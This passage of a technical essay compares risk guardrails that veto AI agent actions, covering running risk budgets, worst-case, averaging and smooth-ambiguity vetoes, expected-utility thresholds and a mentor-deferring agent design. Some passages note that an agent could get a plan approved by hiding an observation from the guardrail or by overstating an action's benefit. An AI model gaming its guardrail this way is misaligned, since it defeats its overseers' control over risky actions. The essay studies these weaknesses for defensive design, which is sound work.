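Splitting R equally among steps wastes some of it when the steps differ in risk. A guardrail can instead keep a running total of approved actions' harm probabilities and veto any action that would take the total above R. If 24 routine steps each have a harm probability of 0.001, 0.026 of R is left for one riskier step, which a fixed limit of 0.002 per step would block.

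With several theories, the guardrail should keep a separate running total of harm probability for each. In the earlier plan with ten steps and ten theories, each theory gives a different step a harm probability of 0.04 and the rest zero. Adding up the highest probability at each step gives 0.40, whereas separate totals give the correct figure of 0.04 under every theory. The guardrail must also keep totals for theories outside the credible set, since a theory may enter the set later and its total must include the earlier steps. As long as the true theory is in the set at every check, its total stays within R, and so does the true probability of harm.

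Budgets make the guardrail much stricter on long tasks. The table shows how many harmless temperature increases a running budget of 0.05 allows before the guardrail blocks the next one.

| Guardrail with a budget of 0.05 | Harm probability charged per increase | Increases allowed |
|---|---|---|
| one that knows the first theory is true | 0.001 | 50 |
| averaging veto | 0.0087, falling to about 0.002 | 15 |
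| worst-case veto, α = 0.05 | 0.02 | 2 |
| worst-case veto, α = 0.005 | 0.60 | 0 |

Once the accumulated risk reaches the limit, the guardrail blocks every action that carries any risk, so even a guardrail that starts out permissive eventually leaves the agent unable to act. If waiting is also risky and the guardrail counts that risk, the total reaches the limit even when the agent does nothing. The guardrail can avoid this by counting only the risk that an action adds to the default.

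An open-ended task has no *n* to divide by. Designers can give the *t*-th action an allowance of R/(*t*(*t* + 1)), because these allowances add up to R however long the task lasts. But with R = 0.05, the tenth action gets only 0.00045 and the hundredth 0.000005. Designers could also reset the budget every day, which limits the risk per day but lets it accumulate across days. If every day used its full 0.05, the chance of harm would pass one half within two weeks. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* lists fixed limits and running budgets as options for a deployment of bounded length, and leaves resets and changing schedules to future work.

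A guardrail can enforce a budget without reviewing whole plans. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) studies guardrails that check an AI agent's emails, payments and other tool calls before they take effect. To cap how much an assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day, for example, the guardrail keeps a daily total for each recipient and blocks any transfer that would take it above the cap. Ray proves that a guardrail of this type can enforce a policy without blocking anything that complies only if every violation happens at a definite step and the guardrail's memory is good enough to recognise that step. A cap meets both conditions, so the problem of accumulation comes from reviewing actions without memory. A risk account is less reliable than a payment total, however, because it adds up estimates. If the guardrail underestimates the same risk at every step, those errors add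 up too.

### A coin toss between two vetoed actions

Suppose a plant's coolant needs two additives. Action A adds an acidic rust inhibitor, and action B adds an alkaline algae treatment. Under the first theory, the coolant is already too acidic, so A on its own may cause a leak. Under the second, it is too alkaline, so B on its own may cause a leak. The theories have equal posteriors, and C is 0.15.

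| Option | Harm under the first theory | Harm under the second theory | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B alone | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| a fair coin chooses A or B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A and B together | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The worst-case veto blocks A and blocks B, but allows a coin toss between them. Once the coin has landed, the veto blocks whichever action it picked. The same happens with any coin that picks A with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75.

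This is the guardrail's version of the coin toss that Raiffa used against Ellsberg's choices in 1961. The toss turns two ambiguous risks into a known risk of 0.1, a hedge that maxmin's uncertainty-aversion axiom supports. Machina and Siniscalchi call two options *comonotonic* if the possible states rank in the same order under both, and mixing such options gives no hedge. If A and B were both most dangerous under the first theory, the guardrail would block a toss between them whenever it blocked both actions.

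Machina and Siniscalchi also mention Brewer's 1963 reply to Raiffa, which argued that the comparison with a coin toss applies only if the player is free to bet on either side. Likewise, the toss in the plant is a hedge only if both additives are available. If the plant has run out of the algae treatment, the agent can only do A or nothing, and the veto on A stands.

As with the feed lines, the later veto is right if C limits the risk of each action, and the toss is worth allowing if C limits the rate of leaks across many plants. Using A at half the plants and B at the other half would hold that rate to 0.1 under either theory without a coin toss. The guardrail can avoid the reversal by checking an action only after the agent makes any random draw, but it then gives up the hedge.

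An averaging veto cannot have this fault, because it always blocks a toss between two actions that it blocks separately. It can still allow a toss between a blocked action and a safe one, then block the dangerous action if the toss selects it. Any fixed threshold can cause this milder reversal.

### Elga's two bets

A well-known argument in philosophy concerns options that look bad separately but good together. In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines someone whose evidence about tomorrow's rain is so thin that her probability for it is a range, from 10% to 80%. She cares only about money, and she knows she will get two offers in quick succession. Nothing she learns between them will affect her opinion about the rain.

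| Choice | If it rains | If it stays dry | Lowest expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| bet against rain | −$10 | +$15 | −$5 |
| bet on rain | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 |
| both bets | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person takes at least one of the bets, since taking both guarantees $5. Someone with a single probability always does, because she takes the bet against rain if her probability of rain is below 60% and the bet on rain if it is above 40%. If she has the range instead, it seems natural to say that each bet is optional, so she may decline both. Elga finds this absurd, though he admits he has no further argument for the premise.

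Elga considers several ways to rule out refusing both bets while letting the agent keep her range of probabilities. She could value every bet at the midpoint of her range, but then she would price a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45. It would be odd if her evidence were too thin to determine an exact probability but enough to determine an exact price. Her range could instead narrow to fit whatever she has just done, but then putting on a rain poncho would make her confident of rain. Finally, a plan or a rule against bad sequences of choices could require her to accept the second bet after refusing the first. Elga replies that the second bet has the same consequences whether or not she was offered the first, so rationality can't require her to accept it in one case and not in the other. He concludes that perfectly rational people have precise probabilities.

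A risk budget breaks the principle behind that last reply. It may allow an action early in a task and block the same action later, even though the risks taken in between are over and caused no harm. That makes no sense to someone who cares only about what can still happen. The budget is easier to defend as a promise to other people about the total risk of a task, which a designer may have good reason to make.

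### Looking ahead

The most successful reply to Elga is that the double refusal comes from short-sightedness. Suppose the person follows maxmin and knows she will still follow it when the second offer comes. If she has taken the bet against rain, she will also take the bet on rain, because holding both guarantees $5, while holding only the first has a lowest expected gain of −$5. If she has refused the first bet, she will refuse the second. Her first choice is therefore between $5 and nothing, so she takes both bets. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepts this point, crediting Seidenfeld and Sahlin and Weirich, and writes that maxmin "escapes the criticisms" in his paper. He adds that the rule has other drawbacks, such as paying to avoid information.

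Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that a maxmin player takes at least one bet whatever her range of probabilities, provided she is certain that she will remember her first choice, keep the same opinion about the rain and choose rationally again. Under a more permissive rule that allows any option that is best under at least one distribution, a player with the same foresight can still refuse both bets, because the rule doesn't settle what she will do next. Chandler adds that she can't be faulted just because taking both bets is better than taking neither, since she is offered one bet at a time and never chooses between both and neither. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, likewise argue against Elga that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

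Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects that real people lack the foresight this reply needs. Someone with no precise opinion about rain on a distant day might or might not pay 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, depending on her mood. If her choices are that unstable, she can't predict her second decision when she makes her first. The objection seems fair for people but is much weaker against a guardrail, whose verdict follows from the posteriors, α and C. The verdict would be unpredictable only if the estimates varied from one run to the next.

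The coolant additives have the same structure as Elga's bets. Added within minutes of each other, they neutralise each other, and the harm probability is 0.01 under both theories. A worst-case veto that assumes nothing will follow A gives it a figure of 0.2 and blocks it, and it blocks B for the same reason. The plant then gets neither additive, although the pair is safe. Foresight helps here too. After A, the guardrail would allow B, which brings the risk down to 0.01. If it expects B to follow with probability *r*, the harm probability of A under the first theory is

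0.2(1 − *r*) + 0.01*r*,

which is within the threshold once *r* is at least about 0.26. The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* leaves room for this, because it predicts the effect of one answer while assuming that its usual rule will govern all the others.

With equal posteriors, an averaging veto allows A and B separately, since each has an average harm probability of 0.1. But it can still block both halves of a safe pair. Suppose a tank has an inlet and a drain. Opening only the inlet may flood the plant, and opening only the drain may run a pump dry, each with a harm probability of 0.2 under every theory. Opening both keeps the level steady, with a harm probability of 0.01. Since the theories agree, the average equals the maximum, and both vetoes block both steps. In Elga's case, a bettor with precise probabilities avoids this problem only because her expected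 monetary gain from two bets is the sum of her expected gains from each, so if the pair is worth taking, at least one bet is. Harm probabilities don't add like this when one step removes the danger created by another, so even someone with precise probabilities goes wrong if she judges each step as though it were the last.

The agent could submit both steps as a package, which the guardrail would approve at 0.01, but that figure is right only if the agent then takes the second step. Ray gives a policy that a guardrail can't enforce if it only checks actions in advance: every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The guardrail can't reverse a payment that has gone through, and blocking the payment beforehand would obstruct an agent that was going to confirm it. A guardrail that can only veto also can't open the tank's drain if the agent stops after opening the inlet. A control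 system with a recovery policy, like the one in the driving experiment, could open the drain or close the inlet.

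## The smooth-ambiguity model as a guardrail

An averaging veto ignores disagreement between theories, while a worst-case veto can let one theory decide everything. Economists have a rule that falls between the two. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, calculate an option's expected utility under each theory, pass each result through an increasing function φ, and then average, using the probabilities μ that the decision maker gives to the theories:

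V(*f*) = Σᵢ μᵢ × φ(expected utility of *f* under theory *i*).

If φ is a straight line, the model ranks options by ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, meaning it gets flatter as it rises, a theory under which an option does badly lowers the option's score more than a theory under which it does well by the same amount raises it.

On Ellsberg's urn, a concave φ gives the choices people usually make. Suppose the player thinks the 60 unknown balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow. A bet on red is worth φ(1/3) in both cases. A bet on black is worth the average of φ(0) and φ(2/3), which is lower because φ is concave. For the same reason, a bet on black-or-yellow, worth φ(2/3), is better than a bet on red-or-yellow, worth the average of φ(1/3) and φ(1).

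### Belief and attitude

In this model, μ represents what a person believes and φ represents how much she dislikes not knowing which theory is right. Maxmin represents both with a single set of distributions. Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of an employer and a worker who have the same information about how effort affects output. An economist may want to know how the best contract changes if the worker becomes more averse to ambiguity. Under maxmin, the economist would have to enlarge the worker's set, and no known result shows how to do that without also changing his information. In the smooth model, the economist can keep μ fixed and make φ more curved.

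A guardrail with a cut-off also mixes belief and caution in α. In a smooth guardrail, the posteriors serve as μ, every theory counts, and the designer's caution appears only in φ.

### The adjusted harm probability

To turn the model into a veto, let harm have a utility of −1 and no harm a utility of 0. An action's expected utility under theory *i* is then −*p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the harm probability that the theory gives. A convenient choice for φ is the exponential function φ(*x*) = −exp(−θ*x*)/θ, where θ is a positive number that sets how cautious the guardrail is. The score becomes −(1/θ) Σᵢ μᵢ exp(θ*p*ᵢ), which is hard to compare with a threshold. But some known harm probability, the same under every theory, would get exactly this score. That *adjusted harm probability* is

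H = (1/θ) × ln[Σᵢ μᵢ exp(θ*p*ᵢ)],

and the guardrail vetoes the action if H exceeds C.

For the temperature increase with θ = 5, the three terms in the sum are about 0.905, 0.099 and 0.201. They add up to 1.205, whose logarithm is 0.186, and dividing by 5 gives 0.037.

| θ | Adjusted harm probability | Verdict with C = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.0087 | allow |
| 5 | 0.037 | allow |
| 10 | 0.162 | veto |
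| 20 | 0.370 | veto |
| without limit | 0.60 | veto |

The verdict changes between θ = 5.8 and θ = 5.9. H is the average at one end of the table and the worst case at the other, which is why Klibanoff and colleagues describe maxmin as a limiting case of their model with infinite ambiguity aversion. For any θ in between, H is at least the average and at most the highest harm probability of any theory, so a smooth veto blocks everything an averaging veto blocks and allows everything that a worst-case veto consulting all the theories would allow.

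H depends on how much the theories disagree, as well as on their average estimate. If ten equally probable theories all put the chance of disaster at 10%, H is 0.10 for every θ. If nine put it at zero and one at 100%, the average is still 0.10, but H at θ = 5 is 0.55.

### No cut-off, no jump

If the third reactor theory's posterior rises from 0.009 to 0.011, passing an α of roughly 0.01, the figure used by a worst-case veto jumps from 0.02 to 0.60. With θ = 5, H rises only from 0.034 to 0.040. A veto either allows or blocks an action, so the verdict still has to change at some posterior. With these numbers, it changes at about 0.014, compared with about 0.08 for the averaging veto.

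The smooth rule also limits the influence of far-fetched theories without a cut-off, as long as θ is moderate. At θ = 5, a theory that predicts certain harm and has a posterior probability of one in a million adds only about 0.00003 to H.

Splitting a theory into variants doesn't change the result as long as the variants divide the original theory's prior among them. If a designer splits the hot-spot theory into three variants, each with a third of its posterior, three terms of 0.067 replace one of 0.201 and the sum stays the same. Under a cut-off, the same split could reverse the verdict. If the designer instead gives all five theories equal priors, the variants' combined posterior rises to about 0.029 and H at θ = 5 rises to 0.091, which is enough for a veto. An average would also change, but here not by enough to reverse its verdict.

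### The feed lines again

The smooth veto weakens the reversal in the feed-line example but doesn't remove it. Before the coin toss, both theories give the plan a harm probability of 0.05, so H is 0.05 for every θ. After the toss, whichever line is selected, one theory gives 0.09 and the other 0.01, and their posteriors are still 0.5 each. With θ = 5, H rises to 0.054, which is below the threshold of 0.06, so the batch goes ahead. With θ = 20, H rises to about 0.065, and the guardrail blocks a batch it had approved. The reversal occurs when θ is above about 13.

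A smaller θ therefore makes the fault rarer, but for any positive θ there are still some thresholds at which the guardrail reverses its decision whatever the result of the toss. The cause is again dilation, because the toss exposes a disagreement that a curved φ penalises.

Savochkin and colleagues worked out when the static model described so far can both be dynamically consistent and satisfy consequentialism. They consider one observation whose two possible results are known in advance. Under a technical condition on the weights, φ has to be exponential for both properties to hold, except in degenerate cases, such as when the theories agree about everything that follows each result.

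The guardrail's φ already meets the theorem's requirement, but the theorem also restricts beliefs. Among theories that make the first result equally likely, what a theory predicts after one result must be independent of what it predicts after the other. The ranking of options after a result must also not depend on how likely a theory made that result. The feed-line theories fail the independence condition because they link the two results. The condition resembles the rectangularity that maxmin requires, and Savochkin and colleagues conclude that it holds in fewer cases than one would hope.

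### The recursive version

The usual repair is to calculate backwards. In *Recursive Smooth Ambiguity Preferences* (2009), Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji developed a version of their model for decisions over time that is dynamically consistent by construction. For a guardrail, suppose an observation has two possible results, and let H₁ and H₂ be the adjusted harm probabilities after each. If theory *i* gives the first result a probability of *a*ᵢ, the plan's figure is

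H = (1/θ) × ln[Σᵢ μᵢ exp(θ(*a*ᵢH₁ + (1 − *a*ᵢ)H₂))].

The guardrail applies φ once to the uncertainty that remains after the observation and again to the uncertainty about what the observation will be.

In the feed-line example, both theories give each coin result a probability of one half, and H₁ and H₂ are equal, so the plan gets the same figure as the batch. With θ = 5, the figure is 0.054, and the guardrail allows the plan and then the batch. With θ = 20, the figure is about 0.065, and the guardrail vetoes the plan at the start.

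Like a rectangular set, the recursive version produces the cautious verdict earlier and requires a timetable of observations. The plan's figure of 0.065 can also be hard to justify by any belief about the plant. The plan's risk is 0.05 under both theories, so any weighting of the two gives 0.05.

The excess caution is milder, though. The earlier two-step plan has a risk of 0.04 under both theories. A rectangular set gave about 0.078, while the recursive smooth rule gives about 0.048 at θ = 20 because it gives weight to the combinations that turn out well as well as those that turn out badly.

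Another drawback is reduced flexibility. In *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023) study people who receive a stream of consumption over a long horizon. They prove that recursive preferences satisfying the standard monotonicity condition always have *constant absolute ambiguity aversion*, meaning that making someone better off by the same amount in every case doesn't change how averse she is to ambiguity. This conflicts with experiments by Baillon and Placido, which favour models in which the aversion can change. No preferences can have all three of the following: recursivity, aversion that falls as people become better off, and the ability to reduce a whole plan to one equivalent sure value for each state of the world. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca propose a weaker monotonicity condition that gives up the third.

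Constant aversion is a fairly good fit for a guardrail, which doesn't have to imitate people. If some background hazard adds 0.02 to the harm probability under every theory, H also rises by exactly 0.02, from 0.037 to 0.057 for the temperature increase at θ = 5, and the penalty for disagreement stays the same. A designer who wanted that penalty to grow with the background risk would need a different φ and would lose some of the tractability.

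Another repair keeps the original approval and changes the weights. Hanany and Klibanoff (2008), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, derive a "smooth rule" for doing so and illustrate it with an Ellsberg urn in which the number of black balls is known but the mix of red and yellow is not. The urn has two equally likely compositions, one with few red balls. After the player learns that the drawn ball isn't yellow, Bayes' rule gives the composition with few red balls a probability of 0.417. The smooth rule gives it 0.459 if she had planned to bet on black and 0.376 if she had planned to bet on red or yellow, so each plan is still best when she carries it out.

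In the feed-line example with θ = 20, the smooth rule would cut the left theory's weight from 0.5 to about 0.17 after the coin picks the left line. H would fall from 0.05 to 0.035, and the batch would go ahead. As with the corresponding repair for maxmin, the drawback is that the theory loses weight even though the coin provided no evidence against it.

### Information and paralysis

Information can still have negative value. With θ = 20, the plant's owner gets her batch only if the guardrail isn't given the coin's result, as under the worst-case veto. Savochkin and colleagues show the same effect with a logarithmic φ and Ellsberg's urn. Before any news, a bet on black or yellow scores 4.21 and a bet on red or yellow scores 4.17. If the player hears that the ball isn't yellow, and updates each distribution but not the weights on them, the scores become 3.69 and 3.98. She would then switch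 bets, and because she can foresee this, she would pay a small amount not to hear the news.

Savochkin and colleagues note that dynamic consistency is an easy way to guarantee that information never has negative value. The recursive version doesn't fully guarantee this for a guardrail. It is dynamically consistent once the timetable is fixed, but the plan's figure at θ = 5 is 0.050 if the coin's result will stay hidden and 0.054 if the guardrail will see it. If C lies between these figures, an agent could still get the plan approved by hiding the result.

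The smooth veto leaves the conflict over testing the pump's seal unchanged, because with only one theory, H equals that theory's harm probability for every θ. It does better than the worst-case veto on trials. At θ = 5, it allows the temperature increase that a worst-case veto with a low α would block forever, and one harmless increase lowers H from 0.037 to 0.017. But at θ = 10, it blocks the increase.

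Whether a fixed C can still veto every option depends on why the options are dangerous. In the overheating reactor example, C is 0.05, and a different option is dangerous under each of the two equally probable theories. The guardrail allows both waiting and emergency cooling when θ is below about 13, blocks only waiting when θ is between about 13 and 28, and blocks both above that. In the middle range, the option it allows, cooling, is the safer one by its own measure. So over a wide range of θ, the smooth veto leaves at least one option available, while the worst-case veto blocks both.

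No choice of θ gets either pump approved, however, because their average harm probabilities are already above C and H is never below the average. This problem doesn't arise when the smooth model is used to rank options, as economists use it.

### Epstein's two experiments

In *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference* (2010), Larry Epstein, who had helped develop the rectangular repair for maxmin, attacked the model's foundations with two thought experiments. In the first, a small urn holds three balls, one labelled *r* and the others labelled *b* or *g* in an unknown mix. The label on a ball drawn from this urn determines the contents of a second urn, which also holds three balls. One is always red. The other two are one blue and one green if the label is *r*, both blue if it is *b*, and both green if it is *g*. Epstein argues that anyone who makes Ellsberg's choices about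 the colour should also make them about the label, since she knows, if anything, less about the labels. But the smooth model treats the contents of the second urn as the "theory", and it requires bets on which theory is true to follow ordinary expected utility.

Epstein then supposes that the player learns more about the mix of labels, for example that neither *b* nor *g* is very rare. Intuitively, a bet on blue should become more attractive. But her weights on the three labels stay equal by symmetry, so the bet can become more attractive in the model only if φ changes. φ then depends on the situation as well as the person, so economists can't measure it in one setting and use it in another.

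In *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (2012), Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji reply that Epstein chose his theories badly. The player's information concerns the mix of labels, so each possible mix should be a theory. They use six labelled balls, two marked *r*, which leaves five possible mixes. Across these theories, the chance of drawing the label *b* ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of drawing a blue ball ranges from 1/9 to 5/9. Both bets are ambiguous, and the bet on the label is more ambiguous, as Epstein said it should be. News that rules out the extreme mixes removes two theories and leaves φ unchanged.

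The reply answers the paradox, but it also shows that the model's result depends on how the designer divides the possibilities into theories. Suppose a designer merges the second and third reactor theories into one, "the reactor may have a fault", with a posterior of 0.10 and a harm probability of 0.078. The average is still 0.0087, so an averaging veto is unaffected. But H at θ = 5 falls from 0.037 to 0.010, because the model treats disagreement within a theory as ordinary risk. A worst-case veto has the same weakness, since its highest figure falls from 0.60 to 0.078. Klibanoff and colleagues advise making the theories detailed enough to represent all relevant information, which is sensible for an urn with five possible mixes but hard to do for a chemical plant.

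Epstein also argues that the model does not distinguish ambiguity from mistakes about known odds. If someone told the player that her weights on the theories were objectively correct, she would face an ordinary two-stage lottery, but she would remain cautious with the same μ and φ. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that learning the true mix of labels leaves only one theory, so the caution disappears. On their account, a guardrail whose weights are known to be correct, as in the exploding bandit, should use the average.

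Epstein's other experiment has two urns, each with 50 balls that are red or blue, filled by people who have never been in contact. He thinks a player who dislikes ambiguity should be indifferent between a bet on red from one urn, a bet on red from the other, and a coin toss between the two bets, because neither bet hedges the other. He thinks she should also prefer a known even chance to a particular ambiguous mixture. Maxmin allows both preferences together, but the smooth model with a concave φ does not.

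Klibanoff and colleagues reject the indifference. The toss halves the player's exposure to each urn, which they compare to spreading an investment across independent risks. They cite an experiment by Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji that found evidence that ambiguity-averse people value such mixtures.

Their position looks stronger for a guardrail. Suppose each of two actions has a harm probability of either 0 or 0.10, with equal weight on each value, and the two probabilities are independent. The worst case is 0.10 for either action and for a coin toss between them. At θ = 20, H is 0.072 for either action and 0.062 for the toss. A company running many plants would have good reason to spread its exposure like this, but doing so would not improve its result under the worst-case rule.

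### Choosing θ

Economists who apply the model usually want φ to match real people's attitudes to ambiguity. Some have inferred φ from choices in Ellsberg-style experiments and then used it to explain share prices, a practice that Epstein said had no justification. A guardrail's designers are choosing a policy, so evidence about the average person's dislike of ambiguity helps them only a little.

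They could instead ask how probable a theory that predicts harm with certainty must be to block an action by itself, when all the other theories predict no harm. With C at 0.05, that probability is 1 in 20 for an averaging veto, about 1 in 520 at θ = 5, 1 in 34,000 at θ = 10 and 1 in 280 million at θ = 20. These figures are easier to argue about than θ, and they show how quickly the rule gets stricter as θ rises. At θ = 20, which sounds moderate, the veto can depend on posteriors smaller than anyone can estimate.

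The same θ also has to handle milder disagreements, and one value may not suit both. At θ = 10 the guardrail can block an action because of a theory with a posterior of 1 in 34,000, yet it allows the feed-line batch that the worst-case veto blocks. Simulations could help find a compromise, although Bengio and colleagues did not include a smooth guardrail among the four they compared in their bandit.

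### Weights and guarantees

Epstein complains that the smooth model needs more inputs than maxmin, because it requires a probability for each theory as well as the set of theories. There is some progress on finding these probabilities for people. *Second-Order Representations* (Evren 2024) describes a broad class of models, including the smooth one, in which a person's choices reveal a unique belief about the theories, which she updates by Bayes' rule. A guardrail already calculates posteriors, so the question is whether they are accurate.

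The smooth veto depends on the exact value of each theory's posterior, whereas a worst-case veto depends only on which side of α the posterior is on. If the true posterior of the third reactor theory is 0.10 and the guardrail's estimate is 0.01, H at θ = 5 is 0.037 when it should be 0.214. In general, if no weight is wrong by more than a factor of *k*, H is wrong by at most ln(*k*)/θ. For a factor of ten, this bound is 0.46 at θ = 5, which is too large to be reassuring, and 0.023 at θ = 100, where the rule is already close to the worst case.

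The exponential form does make some allowance for wrong weights. H is the highest value, over all possible sets of weights, of the average harm probability minus a penalty for how far those weights are from the posteriors. The penalty is 1/θ times the *relative entropy*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) also uses relative entropy to penalise departures from a model. For the reactor at θ = 5, the weights that give the highest value raise the third theory from 0.01 to about 0.17. The average harm probability is then 0.102 and the penalty is 0.065, so H is 0.037. A smooth guardrail can thus be seen as a worst-case rule applied to the weights, with small errors in the weights treated as more plausible than large ones.

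This caution can block a dangerous action even when the average harm probability is low. In the disabled-recorder example, the average is 0.01, but H at θ = 5 is 0.18, so the guardrail blocks the action. It would allow the action if the posterior probability of the "occurred" theory were below about 1 in 520.

The smooth veto loses the guarantee that its figure is probably at least as high as the true harm probability. If the third reactor theory is true, the temperature increase has a harm probability of 0.60, but the guardrail at θ = 5 assigns it a figure of 0.037 and approves it. This can happen without the theory dropping out of any set.

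A weaker promise survives. The sum inside the logarithm is at least as large as the true theory's own term, which implies that

true harm probability ≤ H + (1/θ) × ln(1/posterior of the true theory).

The result that keeps the true theory in Bengio and colleagues' credible set also limits how small that theory's posterior is likely to get. With a prior of one third, the posterior has at least a 95% chance of never falling as low as 1/60. The margin is then about 4.1/θ, or 0.82 at θ = 5. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would require a θ of about 82, or about 198 with a prior of 0.001. At θ = 82, H for the temperature increase is 0.54, close to the worst-case veto's 0.60.

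## Expected utility as a guardrail

The smooth and worst-case vetoes are cautious because they penalise disagreement between theories. A designer can also make a guardrail cautious by keeping the plain average and counting harm as a bigger loss.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose an action brings a benefit B if it does no harm and a loss L if it does, and the default action is worth 0. If the average harm probability is *p*, the action's expected utility is

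(1 − *p*) × B − *p* × L,

which is above zero exactly when *p* is below B/(B + L). The pump owner's loss of 15.7 matched a threshold of 0.06 for this reason. The table applies the rule to the temperature increase, whose average harm probability is 0.0087, with B = 1.

| Loss L | Threshold B/(B + L) | Expected utility of the increase | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.83 | allow |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.13 | allow |
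| 199 | 0.005 | −0.74 | veto |

The verdict changes at a loss of about 114, so a guardrail can block the increase without ambiguity aversion if an accident is bad enough compared with the benefit.

This kind of caution is less selective than a worst-case veto. If another action had a harm probability of 0.0087 under all three theories, expected utility at L = 199 would reject it along with the temperature increase. A worst-case veto with C at 0.05 would allow it and block only the increase, for which the theories give different harm probabilities. A designer who accepts well-understood risks but not poorly understood ones can't express that preference by changing L.

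Doctors have used the same reasoning since Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives a version from expected utility, in which a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the gain from treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm from treating someone who doesn't. If the gain is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat at any probability above 10%.

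### What a fixed threshold leaves out

A fixed C of 0.05 matches expected utility only when the loss is 19 times the benefit. Suppose the loss is 19 but the temperature increase would save little, so B is 0.1. The expected-utility threshold is then about 0.005 and the increase isn't worth its risk, but an averaging veto with C at 0.05 still allows it. If B is 10, the threshold is about 0.34. An action with a harm probability of 0.1 would then have an expected utility of 7.1, but the fixed threshold would block it.

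A fixed C also does not account for the value of the default. If the default is worth D, the threshold becomes (B − D)/(B + L), so a bad default justifies a riskier action. Expected utility could also be used to compare the two pumps that the averaging veto blocked. Switching to the backup adds 0.01 to the probability of harm, so with a loss of 19, it is worthwhile if it saves more than 0.19.

One argument for leaving out B is that the agent may be the one estimating it. If the agent overstates the benefit of the temperature increase tenfold, the threshold at L = 199 rises from 0.005 to 0.048, and the guardrail allows the temperature increase. A guardrail that uses B therefore needs an estimate from someone other than the agent, or at least a cap on the benefit the agent can claim.

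*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) introduces AMV-Guard, a guardrail that takes the stakes into account when it checks AI agents acting on stored memories, which may be out of date. In the paper's example, an agent remembers a shipping address that it saved sixty days ago. The agent should ship routine documents there without checking the address, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable, and decline to ship if it can't. The memory is equally reliable in both cases, and only the harm from an error differs.

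AMV-Guard lets an action proceed only if its expected loss is no more than the loss from abstaining, and it runs a check only if the result could change its decision. Suppose a shipping address has a 10% chance of being wrong, abstaining has a loss of 1, and a check adds a loss of 0.05 and is right 90% of the time. The best policy is to ship without checking if the loss from an error is below about 2.6, check first if it is between 2.6 and 77, and abstain without checking if it is higher. An address that passes the check still has a 1.2% chance of being wrong, so at very high stakes the check's benefit is smaller than the loss it adds.

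On 640 simulated test cases, each run three times, AMV-Guard allowed 44% of the proposed actions. It allowed all the safe ones and made no harmful approvals, compared with a harmful approval rate of 67% when every action went ahead. This isn't a pure test of expected utility, because AMV-Guard also has fixed limits on the expected loss and on the probability of a large loss. The harms were ordinary mistakes, such as messaging the wrong person, which are common enough for the researchers to estimate the resulting losses from training data.

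### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the possibility of a large loss to make an agent wary of anything new. The agent is Bayesian and maximises its expected reward. Its actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows rewards as low as −L. After a long run of high rewards, the agent expects to stay near the top of the range, so by its own estimate a novel scheme offers little gain and risks an enormous loss.

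The agent hands control to a trusted mentor whenever the best value it can expect is −1 or below. This value is a weighted average of future rewards, with later rewards counting less. If the agent gives probability *q* to receiving −L at every step from now on, its expected value is at most (1 − *q*) − *q*L, which is −1 or less once *q* is at least 2/(L + 1). With L = 199, a 1% chance of permanent disaster is enough for the agent to hand over control. The formula for a default worth D gives the same threshold when B is 1 and D is −1.

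Ebtekar and Cohen prove a safety theorem and a performance theorem. The safety theorem covers any event that a computer program can recognise, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. If the shortest such program is K bits long and L is at least 2 to the power K + *c*, where *c* is a fixed constant, the agent's own policy never causes the event before a mentor has. The theorem assumes that the prior covers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

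The proof uses twin worlds like those in Cohen and Hutter's proof for their pessimistic agent, except that these twins give a reward of −L forever after the event instead of zero. If an action would cause the event, the twins' share of the posterior, multiplied by a large enough L, lowers the action's value to −1 or below. The agent then chooses another action or defers to the mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen get this result by averaging over world models, whereas Cohen and Hutter had to take the worst case over a set of them.

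Averaging still requires an extreme value of L. Each extra bit in the description of the event doubles the required L, so an event that takes 100 bits to describe requires an L above 10³⁰. The worst-case guardrail required an α below 10⁻³⁰ to protect a 100-bit theory.

The performance theorem shows that if the true environment is in the prior and actual rewards are never negative, the agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. The number of the first T steps on which it falls noticeably short grows at most slightly faster than T^(2/3). The agent also hands control to its mentors at random to learn from them, less and less often but for longer each time. If each reward counts 99% as much as one a step earlier, then under the paper's schedule mentors choose about 70% of actions around the millionth step and about a quarter around the billionth.

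A larger L makes the agent safer but weakens this guarantee. The theorem bounds the sum of the agent's squared shortfalls, and one term of the bound is 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). The sum can't exceed T anyway, so with L = 199 the bound is uninformative until after about 10¹⁶ steps. The agent may learn much faster than that, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

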